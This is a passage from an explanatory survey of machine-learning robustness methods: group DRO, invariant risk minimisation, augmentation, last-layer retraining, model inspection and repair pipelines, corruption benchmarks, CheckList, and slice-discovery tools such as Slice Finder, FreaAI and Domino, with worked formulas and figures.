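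|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |

The same limits made ordinary training much worse for the small groups. When a network cannot fit every picture, average error is lowest if the errors fall on rare cases. Correcting for the greater risk of memorisation in small groups raised group DRO's result with the strong penalty to 90.5%.

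Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though not for the inputs the model sees after training, so someone must first suspect the shortcut and record it. The labels do not have to be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in the group labels with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong penalty.

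### Looking for relationships that stay the same

Developers may know where their data came from without knowing which shortcut it contains. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses data from several environments, such as different countries, hospitals or years. Suppose cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The relationship between grass and cows varies, while a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both countries. Developers usually shuffle such data together, which discards this evidence that grass is a shortcut.

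Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\left.\frac{\partial R_e(w\Phi)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Φ is the model's output before it becomes a probability, R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier w stays at 1 and is used only to check whether scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. If it would, the derivative of that environment's loss with respect to w is not zero, which adds a penalty.

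Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was below five. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that read every shape perfectly would match the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green, and colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data.

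In the combined training data, colour predicts the label correctly about 85% of the time, so using it reduces the ordinary training loss. The penalty discourages this because the best level of confidence in colour differs between the two environments. For a feature that is right with probability p, the best output is ln(p/(1 − p)). For colour, that is 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, so no single output is best in both. For shape, it is 1.10 in both, so a model that uses shape with this output has zero penalty.

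The penalty has to be strong to change the result. With the usual logarithmic loss, a colour rule fitted to both environments together has a total loss 0.28 lower than the shape rule's. The colour rule's squared derivatives add up to only about 0.015, so the shape rule has the lower penalised loss only if λ is greater than about 19.

On the test data, ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy and invariant risk minimisation 66.9%. The method requires knowing which environment each example came from, and it works only if the shortcut varies in strength between environments. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, it would have seemed as stable as shape and more useful. Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models that stability across enough suitably different environments carries over to new ones, but they could not extend the proof to nonlinear models such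 as neural networks. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies the invariance idea to learning without labels.

### Changing the training examples

Data augmentation changes the training examples instead of the loss. The developer alters inputs in ways that should not affect the answer, so that features destroyed by the alteration become less useful. However, networks often memorise the particular alterations, and a network trained on one kind of blur may still fail on another.

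Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, try to prevent this by mixing many random alterations. For each picture, the method does the following:

1. It builds three chains of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. It applies each chain to the original picture and blends the three results in random proportions.
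3. It blends this mixture with the original, again in random proportions, so that the picture stays recognisable.
4. It repeats the process to make a second altered version.

The model then learns from the loss

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)$$

where p₀ is its set of predicted probabilities for the original picture, and p₁ and p₂ are those for the altered versions. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three sets differ from their average. It is zero if they agree, so the model has to give the right answer and also keep its predictions steady.

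On CIFAR-10 pictures with noise, blur and other damage, AugMix reduced the error rate from 28.4% to 12.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues had excluded from training any operation that overlapped with the test damage, so the improvement did not come from training on the test conditions. But the developer has to know which alterations leave the answer unchanged. A large rotation is harmless for a picture of a cat but can turn a 6 into a 9. Rotating a whole picture also would not separate a gull from the sea behind it, so breaking the shortcut in Waterbirds would require a different alteration, such as swapping backgrounds.

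Adversarial training replaces random alterations with the most harmful alteration a search can find. It is suited to countering shortcuts based on patterns that people hardly notice, since an attacker can change those patterns without visibly changing the picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as solving two nested problems to minimise the worst-case risk over a set of permitted changes.

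The inner problem is to find the permitted change to an input that causes the greatest loss. A typical search starts at a random point within the permitted range, repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss, and moves back into the range if a step leaves it. The outer problem is to adjust the model so that it does better on the altered input. Training alternates between the two, producing new attacks as the model changes.

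The search may miss the worst change, although Mądry and colleagues found that attacks from many random starting points reached similar losses. The developer must also define the permitted changes in advance, and low worst-case loss guarantees nothing about changes outside that set. For example, a model trained against tiny changes to individual pixels may still fail on a picture taken in fog.

### Retraining the last layer

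These methods may not need to change how the whole model learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training often teaches a network the right features but gives the shortcut too much weight. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on the matching background, then tested each model on normal backgrounds and on plain grey ones.

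| Training birds on matching background | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the model that had never seen an exception could recognise the birds once the backgrounds were gone.

A neural network's last layer combines the features computed by earlier layers into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds the output is roughly the sum of one part due to the bird and one due to the background. Suppose a waterbird adds 1 to the score and a land background subtracts 1.5. A waterbird on land then scores −0.5, so the model classifies it as a landbird. If every combination of bird and background were equally common, the background would mislead as often as it helped, and its best weight would be about zero. A waterbird on land would then score 1, and the model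 would classify it correctly.

This is why a small balanced dataset can suffice. The network has already learned to recognise birds from thousands of examples and only needs new weights for features it can already compute. The developer first trains the network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer and trains only the new layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. For Waterbirds, the balanced examples came from a validation set of about 1,200 pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Sagawa and colleagues' experiment had a lower starting figure of 60.0%, presumably because the training settings differed.

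The method needs group labels for the small dataset but not for the main training set. Most rival methods need some too, since even those that train without group labels usually use them to choose their settings. Retraining also depends on the network having already learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues paired simple digits with harder pictures of cars and trucks, and found that if the digit predicted the answer perfectly in training, retraining could not recover the harder feature with high accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

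### Working without group labels

Group labels are expensive, and people can only label the shortcuts they have noticed. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) is part of a line of work on inferring the groups from the data. Some earlier results suggested that labels might not be needed at all, because retraining the last layer seemed to help even when the retraining examples were as unbalanced as the original training data.

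In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method works. They first suspected that ordinary training squeezes the features of each class towards an average dominated by the larger groups, and that fresh data avoid this effect, but their measurements did not support the idea. They then varied the ratio of small-group to large-group examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original data.

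The apparent exceptions involved hidden balancing. One method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each retraining example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gave to the right answer and γ is a setting, and also corrects for class size. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9 from the same class. Waterbirds on land tend to have low values of p, so they gain influence even though nobody has labelled them as a group.

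Hill and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and BERT on four older benchmarks, so their results may not carry over to current large models. The weighting method also assumes that hard examples are hard because they lack the shortcut. A mislabeled picture also has a low p and would gain the same extra influence, and Waterbirds contains some mislabeled pictures.

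## The view that every model should be inspected for its own failures

D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with random seeds imply that a buyer cannot learn a particular model's weaknesses from a description of its training. Advocates of inspection therefore want engineers to examine every finished model, whatever method produced it.

### Maintaining models like cars

In *AI Maintenance*, Chen and Das (2023) of IBM Research compare inspecting models to maintaining cars. Cars go through regular inspections even though the manufacturer has already tested the design, and Chen and Das ask why AI should be any different. In their comparison, a crash test corresponds to a thorough robustness test before release, and wheel alignment corresponds to calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right. The comparison is less exact for wear, because brake pads wear down with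 use, whereas a deployed model stays the same until somebody changes it. The model needs repeated inspection mainly because its inputs change or an update breaks something that used to work.

Chen and Das call their procedure the AI model inspector. The inspector, which they hope to automate, goes through six steps:

1. **Procedural checks.** It collects information from the operator about the model's training data, its deployment and the risks that matter most.
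2. **Passive evaluation.** It measures performance on fixed, representative datasets.
3. **Active probing.** It makes new inputs during the inspection in order to find failures.
4. **Diagnosis.** It calculates statistics from the results to identify likely weaknesses.
5. **Repair.** It trains the model further, or adds or replaces a part of the system.
6. **Retesting.** It runs the same checklist on the repaired model.

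A model that reads X-rays might do well on stored scans but fail when an inspector darkens them. The inspector could train it further on darkened scans and then rerun every test, including the ones the model had passed. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) describes a similar cycle and explains that retraining for robustness can lower a model's overall performance, so developers have to measure both robustness and overall performance again.

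Chen and Das place checks at three points in a model's life. Before training, engineers look for mislabelled or tampered examples and correct or delete them. Between training and release, they look for gaps between the model's performance in development and under realistic conditions. After release, they monitor the model and send it back for new data or an update if its performance falls significantly.

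They also define six levels of robustness, inspired by the six levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the model has |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary training only |
| 1 | Good performance under natural distribution shifts, such as traffic signs against a different sky |
| 2 | Worst-case robustness to one risk, such as adversarial examples |
| 3 | Robustness to several chosen risks, such as adversarial examples, damaged data and shortcuts |
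| 4 | Robustness to all known risks |
| 5 | Robustness that fits human values and user feedback, and extends itself to new requirements |

Chen and Das say that a fixed dataset is probably enough to assess level 1, but that from level 2 upwards an inspector also has to search for the worst cases. They suggest requiring higher levels for high-risk uses, though they set no pass marks. The levels are not strictly cumulative, since adversarial training might bring a model to level 2 but not level 1.

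Chen and Das illustrate the inspector with two cases. One is a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, in which case it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Ordinary test data are unlikely to contain the pattern, so a good test score does little to rule out a backdoor. The inspector can use a few clean examples, sometimes only one per category, to calculate a statistic that separates clean networks from tampered ones. Further training can then remove the backdoor.

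The other case is anomalous inputs, which include adversarial examples and out-of-distribution data. The inspector can look for them by comparing an input with the training data or with known properties of that type of data. For example, speech has regular patterns over time, which a deliberately altered recording may break. The inspector can filter out anomalous inputs and train the model further to handle them.

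Inspection goes further than a model card, a document in which developers describe characteristics such as a model's intended uses and measured performance. Buyers can learn about known weaknesses from a model card, but developers can write one without looking for new weaknesses or fixing any.

The inspector is only a proposal, which Chen and Das call a "conceptual pipeline". They cite earlier methods for each of the two cases but report no trial of the whole procedure, so their article doesn't show how many faults it would find or repair. *AI Model Inspector* (Chen, 2022) had presented it as a research vision. *Exploring and Mitigating Safety Risks for Generative AI* (Chen, 2025) labelled it as a method for models that predate generative AI and matched its tests to newer ones, with problematic prompts, for example, replacing adversarial examples.

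### Software that inspects and repairs

*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system that automates much of this cycle. Its AI agents look for patterns in a model's errors, propose explanations and test them. Before each test, the system records which cases the explanation covers and the size of the predicted effect. It also corrects for the number of explanations it tries, because about five of every 100 false explanations would otherwise pass a test at the usual 5% threshold.

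EvalRx tries the least invasive repairs first, such as rewording the prompt. If these fail, it can add processing steps or outside tools, and then adjust the model's internal calculations while it runs. Retraining comes last and needs a person's approval. EvalRx keeps a repair only if the repaired model beats the unchanged one on separate cases without getting unacceptably worse elsewhere. This check is stricter than repeating the original checklist, because a repair might fix the listed examples but not the underlying fault. Liu and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model family and data type, covering text, images and audio. Performance rose in all 12, by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points, with an average gain of 5.8.

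A good repair depends heavily on the diagnosis. In *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026), AI agents repaired 123 of 162 faulty image models.

| Agent's diagnosis | Models repaired |
|---|---|
| Correct | 115 of 124 |
| Partly correct | 8 of 25 |
| Wrong | 0 of 13 |

The agents also inspected 21 models without faults and left all of them unchanged. In the classification trials, they repaired 41 of 42 models when they knew the fault, but only 14 of 24 when they had to find it themselves. Someone inspecting a model in ordinary use will usually have to find the fault too.

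In *DeepFix* (2026), several AI agents analyse reports of possible faults. Another agent combines their findings, ranks the failures by severity and confidence, and suggests what to fix, but leaves the repairs to the developers.

### Damaged pictures

Passive evaluation requires someone to list the conditions to test beforehand. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) chose 15 kinds of image damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. They applied each kind at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images, creating the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C. They ask developers not to train on these conditions, because the benchmark should measure performance on damage that is new to the model.

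Some kinds of damage are harder than others. Fog often hides an object, for instance, while extra brightness rarely does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each model's errors with those of the older network AlexNet on the same pictures. The corruption error of model f for damage c is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where E is the error rate at severity s. The average over all 15 kinds of damage is the mean corruption error. A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts each model's error rate on undamaged pictures, so that it compares how much the two models deteriorate:

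$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Suppose a newer model gets 24% of undamaged pictures wrong and AlexNet gets 44% wrong. These figures are close to the real ones for ResNet-50 and AlexNet, but the error rates for foggy pictures below are invented.

| Severity of fog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
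|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model's errors (%) | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 300 |
| AlexNet's errors (%) | 64 | 72 | 80 | 88 | 96 | 400 |

The newer model's corruption error is 300/400, or 75%, so it makes a quarter fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is (300 − 5 × 24)/(400 − 5 × 44) = 180/180, or 100%, because fog adds an average of 36 percentage points to each model's error rate.

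ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative corruption error from AlexNet to ResNets. The newer networks did better on corrupted images largely because they did better on all images.

An inspector learns more from a model's scores on each type of corruption than from the mean. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for brightness changes but 89% for frosted-glass blur, so the blur would be the more promising place to look for improvements.

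ImageNet-C's list of conditions is also incomplete. It has several kinds of noise and blur, but *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it has no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects. A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, includes rotations and shifts. It uses sequences of pictures that change slightly from one frame to the next and counts how often the model's answer changes. If the answer changes at 3 of the 30 steps in a 31-frame sequence, the flip probability is 10%. This measure needs no correct labels, but a model that gave the same wrong answer throughout would get a perfect score of 0%.

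### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed CheckList, a method for testing language models. They borrowed the idea from software engineers, who often test what a program does without looking at its code. The tester draws up a table whose rows are abilities the task requires, such as understanding negation, recognising names or coping with typing errors. The columns are three types of test, and the tester tries to fill as many cells as possible.

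The examples below come from sentiment analysis, in which a model judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The failure rates are for a model that Google was selling in late 2019.

| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple cases with known answers | "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Changes something that should not affect the answer | Replacing one place name with another should not change the sentiment | 20.8% |
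| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction | Adding "You are lame" should not make a text more positive | 34.6% |

Only the minimum functionality test requires labelled examples. For the other two, the tester compares the model's answers before and after changing the input. Templates make it easy to produce many cases. A tester can write a sentence with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a noun, then list words for each gap. Five negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns give 1,000 sentences.

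These simple tests exposed faults that did not show up in accuracy on ordinary data. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the ordinary validation sentences that contained negation, but it failed 84.8% of cases such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A version of BERT that answered questions about short texts wrongly named the man as the doctor in 89.1% of texts of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is". It wrongly named the woman in only 3.2% of texts where the man was the doctor.

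To find out whether CheckList helps testers, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a BERT model that detected duplicate questions. They divided the participants into three equal groups and asked them to write only minimum functionality tests.

| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
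| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list of abilities. Templates greatly increased the number of cases but added less than one bug per person, and with six people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a new person who rated the same bugs reached nearly identical totals.

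CheckList also helped an experienced Microsoft team find many unknown bugs in a commercial sentiment model that the team had already tested extensively and that customers were using. The team spent about five hours with Ribeiro and colleagues, thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20.

### Small changes to tabular data

Banks often use models that predict from tables of customer data. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo. They make many slightly altered copies of each customer's record and measure how much the prediction changes. For a numerical variable j, such as a monthly bill, the change in copy k of record i is

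$$\Delta x_{ikj}=\epsilon_{ikj}\,b\,\sigma_j$$

where σ_j is the variable's standard deviation, b is a budget that sets the size of the changes, and ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution. If bills have a standard deviation of $10,000 and the budget is 2%, 99.7% of the changes are smaller than $600. The random numbers can be correlated, so that two bills that usually rise together also rise together in the altered copies.

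Because some customers have more close neighbours in the data than others, an adaptive version of the test makes smaller changes where records are close together.

Categories such as education have no natural distance between them, so Prakash R and colleagues measure distance by differences in outcomes. In their data on Taiwanese credit-card customers, the default rate was 23.5% for people with a university education, 25.6% for those with a high-school education and 19.7% for those with a graduate-school education, so changing "university" to "high school" counts as a smaller change than changing it to "graduate school". The method also permits only combinations of categories that occur in the training data.

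For each customer, they calculate the typical change in the prediction over K altered copies:

$$\mathrm{rPPV}_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_{ik}-\hat y_i)^2}$$

If a model estimates a customer's risk of default at 20%, and three altered copies give 21%, 18% and 22%, the root-mean-square difference from the original estimate is √((1 + 4 + 4)/3), or about 1.7 percentage points. The average over all customers is the model's score, and a lower score means more stable predictions.

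Prakash R and colleagues compared a linear model, a neural network and boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees. The trees were the most accurate on new data but had the largest gap between training and test performance, a possible sign that they had memorised noise. The stability ranking depended on which variables the team changed. With a 5% budget and changes only to numerical variables, the trees were the least stable. When the team also changed sex, education and marital status, the neural network was the least stable.

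The linear model was often the most stable but also the least accurate. Stability is a poor goal on its own, since a model that predicted the same risk for everybody would get a perfect stability score. The team preferred the trees, which were still the most accurate on the altered records. The team traced much of the trees' instability to one of the bill amounts, where small increases made the predicted risk jump up and down. Constraining the model so that its prediction can move in only one direction as the bill rises might fix this.

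### Weighting conditions by likelihood and damage

Mean corruption error gives snow and brightness the same weight, although a camera in a factory will never see snow. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, from the company Neurocat and Volkswagen, instead weight each scenario by how likely it is and measure the damage that errors would cause there. The overall risk is

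$$\hat\rho=\sum_i\alpha_i\hat\rho_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

where α_i is the weight of scenario i and ρ̂_i is the average damage in it. They call each ρ̂_i a key risk indicator.

Suppose a car drives in dry weather 90% of the time and in rain 10%, and that errors in rain do ten times as much damage because the car takes longer to stop. These figures are invented.

| | Dry weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
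| Share of driving | 90% | 10% |
| Error rate | 2% | 8% |
| Damage per error | 1 | 10 |
| Key risk indicator | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Contribution to overall risk | 0.018 | 0.080 |

The overall risk is 0.098, and rain accounts for 82% of it. Eliminating every error in dry weather would reduce the risk only to 0.080, while halving the error rate in rain would reduce it to 0.058. Engineers with time for one repair should therefore work on the errors in rain.

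The result is only as good as the estimates of likelihood and damage. Schwerdtner and colleagues explain that the number of misclassified pixels, for example, would be a poor measure of damage for a self-driving car, because missing a pedestrian in the car's path is much worse than missing one where the car cannot drive.

A trial tested the method on 20 image classifiers, with changes that included noise, fog, rain and deliberate attacks. One alternative training loss made the models more robust to attacks but left their vulnerability to other changes about the same. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. The trial measured damage as the probability of a changed answer and overall risk as a plain average, so it did not show whether a company could estimate realistic weights. The software stores the individual results, so a company can change the weights later without running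 the model again.

### Testing tools in 2026

Some current tools need very little from the user. Users of *Robuscope*, a free online tool from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, upload a classifier's predicted probabilities and the correct answers. Within seconds, they receive a report on which categories the model confuses, how stable its predictions are and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Users can add results for damaged or out-of-distribution data, but they have to produce those results themselves because Robuscope never has access to the model.

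Confiance.ai, a publicly funded French research programme, offers tools that test a model by altering its inputs. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe tools for images and time series, which simulate problems such as camera vibration, sensor failure and loss of focus. The user first sets the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour for a given strength of perturbation. If the model narrowly fails, the user can weaken the perturbation until it passes. This shows how much perturbation the model can tolerate, but the model has still failed the original requirement. The programme has used the process on welding inspection and demand forecasting, but the results are confidential.

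Developers who write their own tests can use open-source code. CheckList includes ready-made typing errors and name changes, and the *robustness package* can train and evaluate both standard and robust models. Technology Networks' *Cars Require Regular Inspection, Why Should AI Models Be Any Different?* recommends IBM's Adversarial Robustness 360, a library for robustness evaluation, for finding errors. Public demonstrations are also available for narrower tasks, such as one listed on *NCTV* that tests how well fake-audio detectors work on damaged recordings.

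None of these tools can show whether the tests are sufficient for a particular use. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) draws on 74 earlier studies to set out 43 requirements for making that judgement. The 128 practitioners who rated the requirements strongly supported 41 of them and proposed another, that an audit should cover components from outside suppliers. Nobody has yet evaluated how well the full set works in real audits.

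## How inspection tools search for unlisted failures

A tester using CheckList finds a problem with negation only if they think to test it. Other tools look for weaknesses that nobody has listed. Many start from a model's errors and search for slices of the data in which errors are unusually common. A slice is a subset whose members share a describable feature. If the data include recorded features such as age or occupation, a program can try combinations of them. Pictures and free text don't come with such features, so some tools group similar errors, and others find or write new test cases close to the ones the model has already failed.

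### Searching combinations of recorded features

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built Slice Finder for data in tables. Its slices are combinations of feature values, such as "country = Germany and sex = male", with numerical features cut into ranges. For each slice S, the tool compares the model's average loss there with its average loss on all the other records, S′, and scales the difference by the spread of the losses:

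$$\varphi=\sqrt{2}\;\frac{\bar L_S-\bar L_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

The effect size is the difference between the average loss in the slice and the average loss elsewhere, measured in standard deviations. If the average loss is 0.50 in the slice and 0.30 elsewhere, and the standard deviation σ is 0.40 in both, the effect size is 0.5. A slice must reach a minimum effect size that the user sets and pass Welch's t-test, which checks whether a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The t-test alone is not enough, because even a trivial difference can pass it in a large dataset.

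Fifteen features with ten values each would give 150 slices with one condition, 10,500 with two and 455,000 with three. Slice Finder therefore starts with the simplest slices:

1. It checks every slice that has a single condition.
2. It reports the ones that pass both checks and does not divide them further.
3. It adds one condition to each of the others, skipping any combination that lies inside a slice it has already reported.
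4. It repeats this until it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the records to separate the model's errors from its right answers. Because the tree's groups do not overlap, it can find at most one of two overlapping problem slices. The step-by-step search was more accurate than the tree at recovering slices that the team had planted by scrambling labels.

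Slice Finder examined a model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest slice it reported was married people, who made up about 14,000 of 30,000 records, with an effect size of 0.58. A much smaller slice, 94 people with a capital gain of $3,103, had an effect size of 0.87. Neither result proves that the model has a fault. If incomes on both sides of $50,000 are common among married people and high incomes are rare among everyone else, any model will do worse on married people.

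IBM's FreaAI (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) needs only the test data and the model's predictions. It builds candidate slices in two ways. For a single numerical feature, it finds the shortest range that holds, say, 90% of the records, then narrows the range to 85% and measures accuracy again. If accuracy falls, the narrower range contains a weak region, and if accuracy rises, at least one of the discarded edges contains one. For combinations of up to three features, FreaAI trains decision trees to predict whether the model was right or wrong, and collects the branches where errors are concentrated.

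FreaAI drops candidates that contain too few records or whose accuracy is not clearly below the model's overall accuracy. It then asks how likely a random draw of the same size would be to do as badly. Suppose the model classified K of N test records correctly, and k of the n records in the slice. The answer is

$$p=\sum_{x=0}^{k}\frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

In a German credit dataset, the model was right on 230 of 300 records overall and on 14 of the 21 with a certain credit history. It would do this badly on about 19% of random draws of 21 records (the p-value), so FreaAI did not report the slice. A slice twice as large with the same accuracy would have had a p-value of about 4%, below the usual 5% cut-off.

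The features can also be computed from the data. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023) suggests applying FreaAI to images and text by first computing properties such as contrast or the number of dictionary words. In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024), Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues summarised each time series by statistics such as its trend, then trained a second model to predict from these statistics where the forecasting model would make large errors.

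### Weak slices that are only bad luck

A search through thousands of slices will find some that look weak by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases everywhere and has no weak spot at all. The probability that a slice of 20 cases contains four or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 20%, is

$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{20}{i}\,0.05^{\,i}\,0.95^{\,20-i}\approx 0.016$$

A slice of this size would look this bad by luck only 1.6% of the time, so an engineer who had picked it in advance would be right to worry. But among 2,000 independent slices of this size, about 32 would look this bad by luck. Real slices overlap. The expected number is still about 32, but the false alarms come in clumps because one chance cluster of errors can appear in a dozen differently described slices.

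In FreaAI's results on frog calls, the model identified the frog's genus correctly for 96.7% of 2,159 recordings, which leaves about 71 errors. The decision trees still produced 2,332 candidate slices, and 1,640 of them passed the 5% test. The smallest slices that passed a stricter 1% test had three recordings. Ackerman and colleagues call the p-value an initial sanity check and leave correction for multiple tests to later work. FreaAI also tests each slice on the same records it used to find it, so the p-value understates the role of chance.

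The three common remedies are to check a suspicious slice on new cases, require stronger evidence when running more tests, or ignore small slices. The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so 5% becomes 0.0025% for 2,000 slices. The table compares these remedies, and its last column gives the chance of catching a slice whose true error rate is 20%.

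| Rule for reporting a slice | False alarms expected among 2,000 slices | Chance of catching a truly weak slice |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 errors in 20 cases | 32 | 59% |
| The same, and again in 20 new cases | 0.5 | 35% |
| Bonferroni: at least 8 errors in 20 cases | 0.006 | 3% |
| Bonferroni with slices of 100: at least 17 errors | 0.02 | 81% |

Correction alone would make the search nearly useless for slices of 20 cases. Larger slices solve both problems, but a rare condition may not have 100 cases. *AutoSlicer* (2022) combines a minimum size with a p-value cut-off. The minimum also saves time, because adding conditions can only make a slice smaller, so the program doesn't need to divide a slice further once it is too small.

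Slice Finder uses a less strict correction called α-investing, which starts with a budget of permitted error, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. Slice Finder tests large slices with big effects first, so real problems should appear early, and it therefore risks the whole budget on each test. α-investing aims to keep the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all discoveries. Unlike Bonferroni's method, it does not require knowing in advance how many slices the search will test.

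### Grouping errors that look alike

Models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays often rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they miss untreated patients. Slice Finder could find this failure only if someone had recorded which patients had a drain. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-step method that works from the images themselves.

A model such as CLIP turns each picture or phrase into a list of numbers called its **embedding**. Similar pictures get similar embeddings, and so do a picture and a phrase that describes it.

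**Slicing.** Domino assumes that every case belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of right answers and its own mix of predictions. Writing z for the embedding, y for the right answer and ŷ for the prediction, Domino looks for the slices that maximise

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

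The method alternates between estimating which slice each case belongs to and refitting the slices to those estimates. If γ were zero, it would group pictures by appearance alone. A larger γ pushes it towards groups that share the same kind of error, such as collapsed lungs that the model classified as healthy.

To describe a slice, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class, so that a group of birds isn't described only as "bird". It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

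To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues made 1,235 settings with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of the slices were rare in training, some had many wrong labels, and some broke a correlation the model could have used as a shortcut. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first out of thousands was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

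Domino missed almost two thirds of the slices, although each setting was known to contain one. On photographs with a shortcut, it also did worse than a simple method that just sorts cases by the correct answer and the model's prediction. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give engineers a false sense of security.

### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, replaced the mixture model with a simpler linear classifier. For each class, they train one on the CLIP embeddings of labelled validation pictures to separate the pictures the model got right from those it got wrong. The failure direction is at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the errors. The further a picture lies in that direction, the more likely the model should be to get pictures of that kind wrong.

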